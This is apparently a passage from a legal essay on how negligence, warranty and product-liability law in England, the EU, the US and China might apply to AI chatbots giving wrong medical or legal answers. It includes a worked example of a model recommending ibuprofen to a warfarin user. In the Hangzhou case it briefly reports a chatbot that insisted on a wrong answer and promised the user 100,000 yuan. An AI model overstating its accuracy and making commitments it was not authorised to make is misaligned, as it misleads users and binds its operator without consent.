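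Under Diamantis's **hybrid standard**, a court would calculate the combined injury rate for all humans and AI systems that perform an activity. An AI system that causes injuries at a higher rate would count as negligent.

A standard based on the combined injury rate of humans and models becomes stricter as safer models take over more of the work. Suppose people ask a million questions about combining medicines. Doctors and pharmacists answer 900,000 of them and cause 90 injuries, while models answer 100,000 and cause five. The combined rate is 95 injuries per million answers, so a model that causes 80 per million passes. If models later answer 900,000 of the million questions and neither group's injury rate changes, the total falls to 55 injuries, and the model that causes 80 per million fails.

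If the model's overall record beat the combined rate, the man would get nothing, even though its answer about ibuprofen was strange. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI*, Diamantis confirmed that a company would not be liable if its self-driving car malfunctioned and killed someone, provided the car was safer than the baseline. This rule gives companies a reason to release only models that make people safer overall, but it abandons the idea that a negligent defendant must answer to the particular person it injured.

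The hybrid standard is also easier to apply to cars than to medical advice. American states record road accidents, and analysts can divide them by miles driven, but nobody keeps a comparable count of injuries per drug question. The court would also have to define the activity. Diamantis refers to what the AI "is meant to undertake", which makes the advertised purpose relevant again. An "AI doctor" answering a question about warfarin would be compared with doctors, but a general assistant might be compared with a group that includes friends and strangers on internet forums, which would set a much lower standard.

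### Diagnoses that are simply right or wrong

English courts have given doctors less room to rely on professional opinion when they are accused of misreading evidence. In *Penney v East Kent Health Authority* (1999), screeners had reported cervical smears as normal, and the women later developed cancer. Experts agreed that a screener should report a slide as normal only with absolute confidence. The Court of Appeal upheld the finding of negligence because the slides showed abnormalities that should have made the screeners doubtful.

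*Muller v King's College Hospital* (2017) concerned a pathologist who missed a skin cancer in tissue from a patient's foot. Mr Justice Kerr distinguished treatment decisions, in which doctors weigh risks against benefits, from "pure diagnosis", in which the answer is right or wrong. He thought *Bolam* still bound him. But he rejected the expert opinion in the hospital's favour, relying on a later House of Lords ruling that courts need not accept professional opinion that does not withstand logical analysis.

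Harry Lambert, in his Outer Temple article, argues that these cases could defeat a health chatbot's defence. If the model misreads a plain figure in a laboratory result, its maker could hardly produce a responsible body of opinion that accepts such mistakes. The warfarin error fits this argument fairly well. Although choosing a painkiller can involve weighing risks, it is false that ibuprofen and warfarin are safe together, and the man had told the model about the warfarin. *Penney* may also help someone who complains that a model should have declined to answer, since the screeners were at fault for giving a clear result when they had reason for doubt.

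But a wrong diagnosis is not automatically negligent. The court in *Penney* still had to consider whether a competent screener could have missed what was on the slides. The screeners had also looked at the slides themselves, whereas nobody at the AI company saw the man's question, because its staff had built and tested the model months earlier. Lambert argues that the company has still assumed responsibility for the diagnosis, which is easier to accept if it sells an "AI doctor" than if it sells a general assistant.

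Kellar and Wishart, the lawyers who warn against ignoring the benefits of diagnostic tools, reply that some errors are inherent in diagnosis, just as some artificial hips fail and aspirin has side effects. They think the right question is whether the product's error rate is abnormal. Their example is software that raises more false alarms about skin cancer than a family doctor but catches more cancers early.

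They make this argument about liability for defective products, and Lambert doubts that it would help a defendant much in negligence, where the court looks at the care owed to a particular patient. A surgeon who leaves a swab inside someone cannot defend herself by pointing to a hundred successful operations. But Lambert leaves too little room for wider benefits. Under the Compensation Act 2006, an English court may consider whether requiring a precaution would discourage a desirable activity. A company could therefore argue that a stricter filter would have produced so many false alarms that the model became useless. But the model's general usefulness would not excuse the company for skipping a simple check for dangerous pairs of drugs.

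### Careless statements

Wrong answers can also cost people money, as when a legal research tool invents a precedent and the client loses the case. The main English authority on careless statements that cause financial loss is *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963). An advertising agency relied on a bank's favourable reference for one of its clients and lost money. The House of Lords held that someone with a special skill who takes responsibility for advice can owe a duty of care to a person who reasonably relies on it, even without a contract. The agency's claim still failed, because the bank had given the reference "without responsibility".

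Section 552 of the *Restatement* is a similar American rule. It makes a business that carelessly supplies false information to guide others in their business transactions liable for their financial losses if they justifiably relied on it. The rule would not cover the man's bleeding ulcer, but section 311 applies to physical harm caused by carelessly false information. Both sections require the injured person to show that relying on the information was justified or reasonable. A man who relies on an "AI doctor" for advice about his tablets has a better argument on that point than one who relies on an assistant whose maker has claimed nothing about health.

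The Civil Resolution Tribunal decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) under the law of careless statements. The customer had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that its chatbot's statement about bereavement fares was wrong, that the airline had been careless, and that he had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money. The chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct rule, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should check one part of the airline's website against another. It awarded the customer 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages.

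The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care, but did not identify any test or check that the airline should have carried out. In practice, the chatbot's wrong answer and Air Canada's failure to provide any information about how the chatbot worked were enough for that finding. The legal scholar Steve Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called the ruling "a low-level decision" with rather superficial analysis. A company with evidence of careful testing could do better than Air Canada did.

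The taskforce's statement suggests an English court could reach the same result. According to A&O Shearman, a court would probably treat a chatbot's words as the business's own if the business presents the chatbot as communicating with its authority. A clinic that put the model on its website under its own name would fit that description. The taskforce thinks the developer of a model or application is unlikely to count as the maker of the chatbot's statements, especially if the developer clearly labels the output as AI-generated and unreviewed.

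This would be a serious obstacle for the man under label C if he sued only over the answer about ibuprofen. But the taskforce accepts that a provider may still make implied statements about how it developed and tested its tool, or about the tool's accuracy. The name "AI doctor" arguably implies that someone has tested the product on a doctor's work and found it good enough. If nobody has, the man could sue over the name, which the company itself chose.

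### How reliance affects the precautions owed

A court that finds a duty of care must still decide how much care was enough. Learned Hand, the judge in the tugboat case, suggested a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), which concerned a barge that broke loose while its attendant was away. He compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). A defendant who fails to take the precaution is negligent if

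B < P × L

Suppose a model gives 1,000,000 answers about medicines and 0.5% of them, or 5,000, are wrong. Each wrong answer that someone acts on without checking causes an average loss of $5,000. When the company sells the model as a general assistant, users act on 2% of the wrong answers without checking, so there are 100 harmful errors and the expected loss is $500,000. If the name "AI doctor" raises that share to 20%, there are 1,000 harmful errors and the expected loss is $5,000,000.

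The company could prevent these errors by spending $2,000,000. The formula requires this precaution when the company sells an "AI doctor" but not when it sells a general assistant, although the model is equally accurate in both cases. The expected loss equals this cost when users act on 8% of the wrong answers. Under label B, the result would depend on how many errors doctors catch before they reach a patient.

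Courts rarely have such figures, and juries do not usually do the calculation. The numbers here are invented, and only experiments can show how much a label changes people's reliance. Even so, the formula shows that an injured person should try to prove that the company's claim made people more likely to act on a wrong answer without checking it.

The result also depends on how serious the errors are. If the average loss were $50,000 instead of $5,000, the general assistant's expected loss would also be $5,000,000, and its maker would owe the same precaution. A company that makes no medical claims may therefore have to guard against errors about dangerous drug combinations, even if it doesn't have to guard against errors about minor ailments.

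The number of answers also matters. At the original loss of $5,000 per error, a general assistant that gives 10,000,000 answers would also cause an expected loss of $5,000,000, even if users act on only 2% of its errors. Its maker could therefore owe any precaution with a one-off cost of $2,000,000, such as extra training. Review by a pharmacist at $2 per answer is different because its total cost rises with use. The expected loss per answer is 50 cents for the general assistant and $5 for the "AI doctor", so only the seller of the "AI doctor" would have to pay for the pharmacist.

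## Warranty and fitness for purpose

A company that took every reasonable precaution should win a negligence case, but it can still lose a warranty case if it promised a result and did not deliver it. American sales law recognises three kinds of promise about a product's quality, and a seller can make any of them unintentionally.

### Three promises in American law

Under Section 2-313 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a seller gives an express warranty by stating a fact about the goods, making a promise about them, describing them or showing a sample, as long as this becomes "part of the basis of the bargain" (New York State Senate, *Express Warranties by Affirmation, Promise, Description, Sample*). The seller does not have to use a word such as "guarantee", but mere opinion or praise creates no warranty (Public.Law, *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 2-313*).

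Buyers do not have to prove that they relied on a particular statement, according to the official comments in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text*. The same page summarises a Hawaii case in which the seller of a crane described its treads as 30 inches wide when they were 24. The court found a breach, but it found no warranty in the seller's advertisements because nothing showed that the buyer had seen them.

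"99% accurate on drug interactions" is clearly a statement of fact. Under label B, "cites its sources" is a description, so an invented citation would break the warranty, but a wrong answer with a real citation might not. "AI doctor" is also a description, though the two sides would argue about what it describes. A demonstration could also create a warranty. If a video on the company's website shows the "AI doctor" asking about other medicines before it recommends a painkiller, the man on warfarin could argue that his copy had to do the same.

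Section 2-314 contains the implied warranty of merchantability, a promise that goods are fit for their ordinary purposes. The study guide *Sales and Leases* points out that the warranty applies only to sellers who regularly deal in goods of that kind. The advertised purpose helps to show what kind of product the buyer bought. Checking medicines is an ordinary use of an "AI doctor". It may also be an ordinary use of a general assistant, whatever the maker advertises, because many people ask general assistants about their health. But a buyer could reasonably expect better answers from the "AI doctor".

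Section 2-315, on fitness for a particular purpose, applies only if, when the contract is made, the seller has reason to know the buyer's particular purpose and the buyer is relying on the seller's skill or judgment to provide something suitable (D.C. Council, 1963). The official comments published with it give the example of shoes, which people ordinarily use for walking, though a seller may know that one customer wants a pair for climbing mountains. An advertisement to the general public usually describes an ordinary purpose, so it is covered by the express warranty and merchantability instead. A buyer who insists on a particular brand is not relying on the seller's judgment.

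Suppose a clinic that treats only patients on blood thinners explains its needs to a seller, who recommends the clinicians' tool. The clinic would have a strong claim under section 2-315 if the tool missed warfarin. The man under label C has a weaker claim because he subscribed before he mentioned his back or his tablets. His claim would be stronger if the app had prompted him to list his medicines before offering him a subscription. Since American sellers can usually disclaim both implied warranties, many buyers can rely only on the express warranty.

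### Digital content in Britain and the EU

Britain's *Consumer Rights Act 2015* gives consumers three rights when they pay for digital content, such as software and apps. Section 34 requires the content to be of satisfactory quality, which can include safety and fitness for its usual purposes. Section 35 requires it to be reasonably fit for any particular purpose the consumer made known to the seller, unless the consumer did not rely on the seller's skill or could not reasonably do so. The Act's explanatory notes suggest that an email sent just before downloading an app would not be enough to secure this right, but that an email discussion with the seller would. Section 36 requires the content to match the seller's description.

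The EU's equivalent is *Directive (EU) 2019/770 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019). Article 7 requires the product to meet the terms of the contract, including fitness for any particular purpose that the consumer made known and the seller accepted. Article 8 also requires the qualities that consumers can reasonably expect from a product of that type.

Both laws take advertising into account, even when it is not the seller's own. Section 34 covers public statements by the producer as well as the seller, and Article 8 covers those by anyone earlier in the supply chain. A small firm that builds an "AI doctor" on another company's model may therefore have to meet that company's claims about the model's medical ability. The firm can avoid this obligation if it could not reasonably have known about the statement, if the statement was publicly corrected before the sale, or if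 it could not have influenced the buyer.

Sellers cannot exclude these rights in their terms, but they can lower expectations by disclosing specific shortcomings. In Britain, a fault does not make the quality unsatisfactory if the seller specifically drew the consumer's attention to it before the contract was made. In the EU, the consumer must also accept the shortcoming expressly and separately, for example by ticking a box. "I understand that this product does not check my other medicines" might be specific enough, though it would fit poorly with advertising the product as an "AI doctor".

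Section 39 of the British Act could matter a great deal for chatbots. When a consumer sends data to the seller's computers and receives data back, the rules on quality, fitness and description apply to the content the seller sends back "on each occasion". The man can argue that the answer about ibuprofen was itself digital content and had to be satisfactory. The company would reply that he bought access to a program, which a court should judge as a whole.

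The British rights generally apply only if the consumer pays money, although ministers can extend them. The EU directive also applies if the consumer provides personal data and the company uses it for something other than supplying the service or complying with the law. If the company behind a free "AI doctor" used patients' conversations for marketing, the product would therefore fall under the directive but not under sections 34 to 36. The directive excludes healthcare and professional advice but, according to its recitals, covers health apps that people can get without going through a health professional.

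### Goods or a service

A hospital that buys the clinicians' tool does not have these consumer rights. In England, a business that sells goods to another business impliedly promises that they are of satisfactory quality and, where the buyer relies on the seller's skill, that they are fit for a purpose the buyer has made known. A business that supplies a service impliedly promises only reasonable care and skill. The American warranties of merchantability and fitness also apply to goods, so in both countries the hospital's position depends on how a court classifies software supplied online.

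English law is unsettled on whether software counts as goods. In a dispute over a software company's payments to its sales agent, the Court of Appeal kept the traditional rule that goods must be tangible. Blake Morgan's *Digital content in the consumer world* reports that Lady Justice Gloster pointed to the 2015 Act, in which Parliament had created a new category for digital content instead of adding software to the definition of goods. The EU's Court of Justice later took a different view in the same dispute, and Harry Lambert argues in his Outer Temple article that the method of delivery should no longer matter. But the EU ruling concerned the rights of commercial agents and software supplied under a permanent licence, whereas a monthly subscription to a model that runs on the provider's computers looks more like a service.

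American courts have often treated software that customers install as goods, but they are less willing to do so when it runs on the supplier's computers. The official comments to section 2-313 leave courts free to recognise warranties outside ordinary sales, so a judge could apply the same rules to hosted software by analogy. The distinction also matters less when the supplier has made an express promise, because suppliers of services must keep those too.

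### Promising care and promising a result

The English case of *Greaves v Baynham Meikle* (1975) shows that the two kinds of duty can coexist. A contractor agreed to provide a warehouse for oil drums and hired structural engineers to design it. The engineers knew that loaded fork-lift trucks would run across the first floor, but within months the floors began to crack. According to Estates Gazette's *Greaves & Co (Contractors) Ltd v Baynham, Meikle & Partners*, the contractor owed the owner a warehouse fit for its purpose, however careful the contractor had been.

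Lord Denning explained that professionals normally promise only reasonable care, so a surgeon does not promise a cure and a solicitor does not promise to win. But a dentist who makes false teeth must supply teeth that fit. The engineers lost because, on the particular facts, they had impliedly promised a design that could withstand the trucks. Another judge emphasised that the law does not read such a promise into every engineer's contract.

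A doctor's promise to take care has value because the doctor then takes care over the patient. The seller of an "AI doctor" might like to promise only that much, and so not promise correct answers, but nobody at the company takes care over each user's question. When a user asks whether two drugs are safe together, the product is also doing a defined job with a checkable result, which is more like making false teeth than performing surgery.

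In *MT Højgaard v E.ON* (2017), a contractor designed and installed the foundations of two offshore wind farms. The contract required it to follow an international standard, J101, which had a value that was wrong by a factor of about ten. The foundations began to fail soon after completion, and the repairs cost €26.25 million. Keating Chambers' *Fitness for purpose the Supreme Court overturns the Court of Appeal* notes that the trial court did not consider the contractor negligent.

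The contractor still had to pay, because the contract also required a design that would ensure a 20-year lifetime. The summary in the UK Supreme Court's *MT Højgaard A/S (Respondent) v E.ON Climate & Renewables UK Robin Rigg* (2017) gives two possible meanings of that requirement. The contractor might have promised that the foundations would last 20 years, or that experts could objectively expect the design to last that long. The judges did not have to choose between these meanings, because the foundations failed under both. They said that a contractor who agrees to achieve a stated result generally takes the risk that the agreed design cannot produce it.

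An AI company could be in the same position if it promised 99% accuracy after testing its model on a respected medical benchmark that turned out to contain wrong answers. Its reliance on the benchmark might have been reasonable, which would help it defend against a negligence claim but would not make the promised figure true.

### Fitness when some answers will be wrong

Lawyers can usually judge traditional software by the number and severity of its defects, but AI is harder to assess, as Lavy and colleagues point out in *The Law of Artificial Intelligence*, which Lambert quotes. An engineer can test a floor by driving a loaded truck over it, but a chatbot accepts any question a user can type, and some of its answers will be wrong. A court could read "fit for purpose" in at least three ways.

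On the strictest reading, a fit product makes no serious errors. The man under label C would then win with a screenshot of a single serious error. So would a hospital under label B, even though the seller expected its doctors to check the answers. No current model could meet this standard across medicine, since even the best system in Wu and colleagues' study sometimes risked severe harm. The explanatory notes to the 2015 Act also state that complex software normally has some bugs.

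But the law sometimes holds sellers to this standard. In *Frost v Aylesbury Dairy* (1905), a dairy sold milk that carried typhoid, and the customer's wife died. The dairy was liable even though it could not have discovered the infection, and its safe deliveries were no defence to the infected one. If section 39 makes each answer a separate item of digital content, the man can compare his answer to the infected milk.

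A court could instead ask whether the error rate stayed within the seller's claim. This test suits measured claims, but under it one wrong answer doesn't prove a breach. If the seller promised 99% accuracy, the man should expect one wrong answer in a hundred. He would need test results showing that the true error rate was higher, and he would still have to link the broken promise to his ulcer.

Suppose the true error rate is 3%. Out of 1,000 answers, 30 are wrong, but ten would have been wrong even if the seller had kept its promise. If nothing distinguishes the 20 extra errors from the other ten, there is a two-thirds chance that the man received one of the extra errors. That would probably satisfy a civil court, which asks what is more likely than not. If the true rate is 1.5%, only five of the 15 errors are extra, and he would probably lose. With a claimed error rate c and a true rate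 r, he needs

(r − c) / r > 1/2, or r > 2c

On this reasoning, a seller whose model made errors 50% more often than advertised could owe injured users only a refund. The reading also gives little protection to someone who bought an "AI doctor" or a tool that "cites its sources", because neither claim contains a figure, and a seller could avoid the test by never publishing one.

The remaining possible standard is that the product must be at least as good as the alternative the user gave up. For a doctor using label B, the alternative is often a drug reference. In Ceylan and colleagues' study, GPT-5 missed major interactions that UpToDate lists, so a tool with that record would be a poor substitute for UpToDate. Under label C, the alternative might be a doctor, a pharmacist or nothing. Wu and colleagues found that doing nothing was riskier than following any of the systems they tested, so almost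 any model would pass if the court compared it with doing nothing. But a company that calls its product a doctor invites people to use it in place of one, so it should have to accept a comparison with a doctor, whoever the user is.

Section 34 judges quality partly by the product's description and price, which suggests that the choice of reading should depend on what the seller advertised. A seller who publishes a figure should have to meet it, and a product sold as an "AI doctor" should have to match a doctor at the job the user gave it. The strict reading makes most sense for narrow jobs that ordinary software can do reliably, such as looking up two named drugs in a list of dangerous pairs. On that reading, the man would have a good legal claim under label C. Under label B, the hospital would have a good claim if the seller had advertised interaction checking, but a weaker one if the seller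 had promised only to find and cite relevant documents.

### Who can sue, and for what

A warranty mainly protects the buyer. Under label C, the man can sue if he paid for the app. Under label B, his doctor or the hospital made the contract, so in England he usually cannot enforce it. American states let some people other than the buyer rely on a warranty, but they differ on how many. The EU directive gives consumers rights against the business that sold them the product and leaves claims against a separate developer to national law.

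The remedies in the 2015 Act suit faulty software better than harmful advice. A consumer can ask for a repair or replacement and, if that fails, for some or all of the price back. A corrected answer won't help a man who already has a bleeding ulcer, and a refund would cover only his subscription. The Act also lets him claim damages under general contract law, which can include compensation for an injury, although a product liability claim is more usual. The EU directive leaves damages to national law, but if a fault comes to light during a subscription, the seller must prove that the service met the required standard.

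Warranties may be more useful to businesses that lose money because of a model's error. If a law firm's research tool produces a fake precedent, the firm could claim its wasted costs without proving that the developer was careless, unless the contract limits the developer's liability, as many business contracts do. According to A&O Shearman, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce expects contracts to be the main way of allocating liability for AI.

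As of December 2026, no court appears to have applied these warranty rules to a language model's wrong answer. People have brought other kinds of claims instead. Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* (2025) describes a radio host who sued for defamation after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a lawsuit. The claim in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* was for negligent misrepresentation.

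A Chinese case comes closest. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) reports that a man named Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about university admissions and received wrong information about a campus. The chatbot insisted it was right and promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. He sued for 9,999 yuan. In December 2025, the Hangzhou Internet Court held that the promise did not bind the company and that Liang could not reasonably have relied on it. An American user might try a similar argument, because the comments to section 2-313 allow an assurance made after a sale to change the contract.

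The Hangzhou court also treated the chatbot as a service, partly because its output had no stable quality that anyone could inspect. It therefore required proof of fault. The company won because it had warned users about errors and taken the usual technical measures to reduce them. The court added that providers in fields such as healthcare must meet higher technical requirements, so the seller of an "AI doctor" could not count on the same result.

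## When a wrong answer is a product defect

Under label B, the patient usually cannot rely on the hospital's warranty, but he can sue the company over a defective product without proving that the company was careless. He would have to prove that the clinicians' tool was a product and that it was defective, and both are difficult when the harm came from text on a screen.

### The new European directive

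The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, which replaces a 1985 law, counts software as a product, whether or not users pay for it. A company counts as the manufacturer if it develops a product or presents itself as the maker by putting its name on the product, so a small firm that sells another company's model as its own "AI doctor" is a manufacturer. No contract can limit the firm's liability to the injured person.

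The model's developer can also be liable, as the maker of a defective component. It would probably argue that its model was safe enough as a general-purpose component and became unsafe only when the firm sold it as a doctor. That argument is weaker if the developer promoted the model to health companies.

The directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text said after 9 December, so neither the old law nor the new one covered products placed on the market that day. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May.

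Many chatbots are older than that, and the 1985 law still governs them. But according to one of the directive's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before its articles), a substantially modified product counts as newly supplied when it is changed. A change can be substantial if it alters the product's purpose and increases the risk in a way the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee. Turning an old general assistant into an "AI doctor" could qualify, although a court might require a change to the software as well as the name.

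### How the claim affects the test

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider all the circumstances, including the product's presentation, such as its labelling and instructions. Someone who opens an app called "AI doctor" is entitled to expect more care over drug combinations than someone who opens a general assistant. According to a recital, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a "not medical advice" disclaimer would not be a complete defence.

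Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use as well as presentation, so a company can't protect itself just by claiming very little for its product. A company that makes a popular general assistant knows that people ask it about drugs, so even under label A the company has to make those answers reasonably safe.

The court also considers the specific needs of the group the product is intended for. A tool that is safe enough for doctors may therefore be defective if the company sells it to the public. But if the tool is defective even for doctors, the company cannot reduce what it owes the patient by blaming the doctor for missing the error. Under Article 13, only the fault of the injured person, or of someone they are responsible for, can reduce the company's liability.

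Another factor is whether a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage" has failed to do so, as when a smoke alarm stays silent in a fire. A program sold to check medicines for interactions is similar, because people use it only to avoid harm. An "AI doctor" has many other purposes, and a general assistant doesn't have this purpose. So on this factor, a seller could risk more by claiming that a product "checks your medicines for interactions" than by calling it an "AI doctor".

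Companies often correct their models after an error. Harry Lambert asks in his Outer Temple article whether a model that invents a diagnosis today and is fixed tomorrow was defective when it caused the harm. Under the directive, a better version does not by itself prove that the earlier one was defective. But a company that controls its software cannot escape liability by showing that an update caused the defect, or that the defect arose later because the company failed to supply an update needed for safety.

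### Evidence the company holds

As in a negligence case, the company holds most of the evidence. If the man on warfarin presents enough evidence to make his claim plausible, Article 9 requires the company to disclose relevant evidence, to the extent necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets. If the company fails to disclose the required evidence, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product is defective.

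Article 10 also presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction during reasonably foreseeable use caused the damage. Listing ibuprofen as dangerous with warfarin and then recommending the two together is arguably an obvious malfunction. It is less clear whether an answer that is just wrong qualifies, because the company can say that the software ran normally and that all models make mistakes.

If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect once the man shows that one is likely. A recital gives machine learning as an example of such complexity. Once he establishes the defect, the court presumes that it caused his injury if the injury is typical of that defect. Serious bleeding is typical of taking ibuprofen with warfarin, so he should benefit from this presumption too. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

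The company can also defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. This defence should rarely work when a model misses a dangerous drug combination, because researchers have already published tests showing that models overlook a patient's medicines. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, report that Finland's draft law omits the defence, although most of the other drafts include it.

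### Bodily harm and lost money

The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work, and the loss of data that the owner does not use for work. The man could claim the wages he lost while in hospital because his injury caused that loss. But a recital excludes "pure economic loss", meaning money lost without any such damage.

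Suppose a tenant asks an "AI lawyer" how long she has to claim €20,000 from her landlord. It gives her the wrong deadline, and she loses the claim. Even if the answer is as wrong as the one about ibuprofen and the seller's claim was as bold, she can't recover the money under the directive. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) describes the same limit for AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users: a company that sells one under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people but not for lost money.

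There are exceptions: the tenant might develop a depressive illness that a doctor attributes to the lost case, or the "AI lawyer" might delete her family photographs. But someone who loses money because of an AI legal assistant must usually rely on contract or negligence. A proposed EU directive on AI liability would have made some negligence claims easier to prove, but the European Commission withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discussed the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October that lawmakers were divided over bringing such rules back.

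### Which countries have passed the law

The member states have until 9 December 2026 to turn the directive into national law, and many will be late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in August that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Another 12 states had draft laws, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress.

Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to Nicolas (2026) in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*. In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a bill in November, but Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026) gives a proposed starting date of 1 January 2027. Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, as Januschewsky (2026) noted in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

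If a country misses the deadline, the man generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company. Its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and he may be able to claim compensation from the state. Northern Ireland must also adopt the new rules by 9 December, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*, so a patient in Belfast could soon have a stronger claim than one in London.

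### Bad advice in a newspaper

Even where the directive applies, the company can argue that its software worked and that only the information was wrong. The leading EU case is *VI v KRONE* (2021). An Austrian newspaper's herbal medicine column told readers with rheumatic pain to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader left it on for about three hours and had a toxic reaction.

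The EU's Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product. In its view, the advice was a service, unrelated to the characteristics of the printed paper, and the 1985 directive did not cover services. The reader could still bring other claims under national law, such as one for carelessness.

Recital 13 of the new directive keeps part of this distinction. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product even when users access it over the internet. But it also states that information is not a product, so the rules do not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. BVMed (2026), a German medical technology association, described the German bill in the same terms. An app that gives medical advice is therefore a product, but the recital leaves open how a court should treat a sentence that the app writes.

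### A mushroom guide or a flight chart

American courts have faced a similar problem with books. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to pick wild mushrooms, ate poisonous ones, and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court refused to apply product liability to the ideas and expression in a book, partly because strict liability could discourage people from sharing what they know.

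The same court had reached a different result in *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981), which followed an airliner crash near Las Vegas. The figures on the pilots' approach chart were correct, but its top and side views were drawn to different scales, which could mislead a pilot who glanced from one to the other. The court treated the chart as a defective product. In *Winter*, it compared such charts to a compass, and the mushroom guide to a book about how to use a compass.

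A company would compare its model to the guide. The model's answers are words, which harm nobody until someone believes them and acts on them. A reader who found the same sentence about ibuprofen in a magazine would have no product liability claim, and it seems odd to give him one because he read it in an app. People also ask chatbots about history and politics, and a company strictly liable for harmful answers might stop its model from discussing difficult subjects.

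The man has several good replies. A newspaper reproduces what a writer has written, whereas the model is designed to work out a new answer from his question and his medicines. The court in *Winter* suggested that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might be comparable to a chart. Much medical software can also harm patients only by giving wrong information, such as the wrong blood sugar level. If recital 13 excluded everything a program displays, the directive would do little for those patients. A smoke alarm that stays silent also does harm by failing to inform people, and it is clearly a product.

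The man's argument is stronger for narrow questions with checkable answers. An answer about whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin is like an instrument reading, while an essay on the causes of back pain is more like a book chapter. The advertised purpose could help a court decide which comparison fits, because a seller who offers to check medicines for interactions is offering an instrument. The name "AI doctor" is less helpful because it raises expectations of safety but also suggests advice, which *KRONE* treated as a service.

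Courts could separate errors in a source from errors in processing it. If the clinicians' tool under label B accurately quotes a guideline that is wrong, the error is in the information, much as in *KRONE*. If the tool invents the guideline, or overlooks warfarin in the patient's record, the error is in the software's processing. This approach would not settle every case, since a model can repeat a false statement it learned in training. But it gives effect to both parts of recital 13 without making software companies liable for every mistake in the medical sources their tools use.

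### American law on false claims and defective apps

In the United States, an injured person can sometimes sue over a product's advertising without proving that the product was defective. Under section 402B of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a business that sells goods is liable if it misrepresents an important fact about them to the public and a consumer is physically harmed by justifiably relying on the statement. The business is liable even if it honestly and carefully believed the statement, and even if the consumer did not buy the goods from it. Section 9 of the later *Restatement (Third)* on product liability covers fraudulent, careless and innocent misrepresentations made in connection with the sale of a product.

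In *Hauter v. Zogarts* (1975), the Supreme Court of California held the makers of a golf training device liable for a false statement on its package. The package said that the device was completely safe and that the ball would not hit the player. The ball hit a 13-year-old boy on the head and caused brain damage.

A company can also be liable to a patient for a statement it made to his doctor. In *Crocker v. Winthrop Laboratories* (1974), a drug company's representative assured a doctor that a painkiller was not addictive. The patient became addicted and later died. The Supreme Court of Texas held the company liable because the doctor had relied on the assurance. Under label B, a company that tells doctors its tool never misses a dangerous interaction could likewise be liable to their patients. A claim based on the name "AI doctor" is harder to make because the company would argue that the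 name states no definite fact. Not every state has adopted these rules, and the man would still have to show that software counts as goods or a product.

The main American ruling on that issue for chatbots is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). A mother sued after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to characters on Character.AI, killed himself. When the company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, Judge Anne Conway treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about the ideas or expression in it.

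The ruling gives the man a reason to word his complaint carefully. If he complains that the model's answer was false, the company will say he is suing over expression. He would do better to complain that the app had no step for checking a recommended drug against the medicines he had listed, or for declining to answer when it couldn't check. Both complaints concern the same sentence about ibuprofen, so a later court might find the distinction artificial. Judge Conway also ruled before either side had presented evidence, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app in that case was defective.

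Congress could settle the question by passing the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court for unreasonable design, missing warnings, broken express warranties or unreasonably dangerous defects. The Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

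### Abnormal errors in British law

In Britain, under section 3 of the Consumer Protection Act 1987, a product is defective if it is less safe than "persons generally are entitled to expect", taking its marketing into account. The Act contains no presumptions like those in Article 10, so even if the man showed that software is a product, he would still have to prove the defect.

*Gee v DePuy* (2018), a case about metal-on-metal artificial hips, supports Kellar and Wishart's argument that courts should look for an abnormal rate of errors. All artificial hips can wear out and need replacing, so the judge did not treat a hip's failure as proof of a defect. She asked whether this model was much more likely than other hips to need replacing within ten years. The patients lost because they could not prove that it was.

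The man could rely instead on *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), in which patients caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors knew that a small share of donated blood carried the virus, and at first nobody could test for it. The judge still held the infected blood defective because the public had never accepted that risk. If a court treated a wrong answer like an infected bag of blood, the quality of the model's other answers would not matter.

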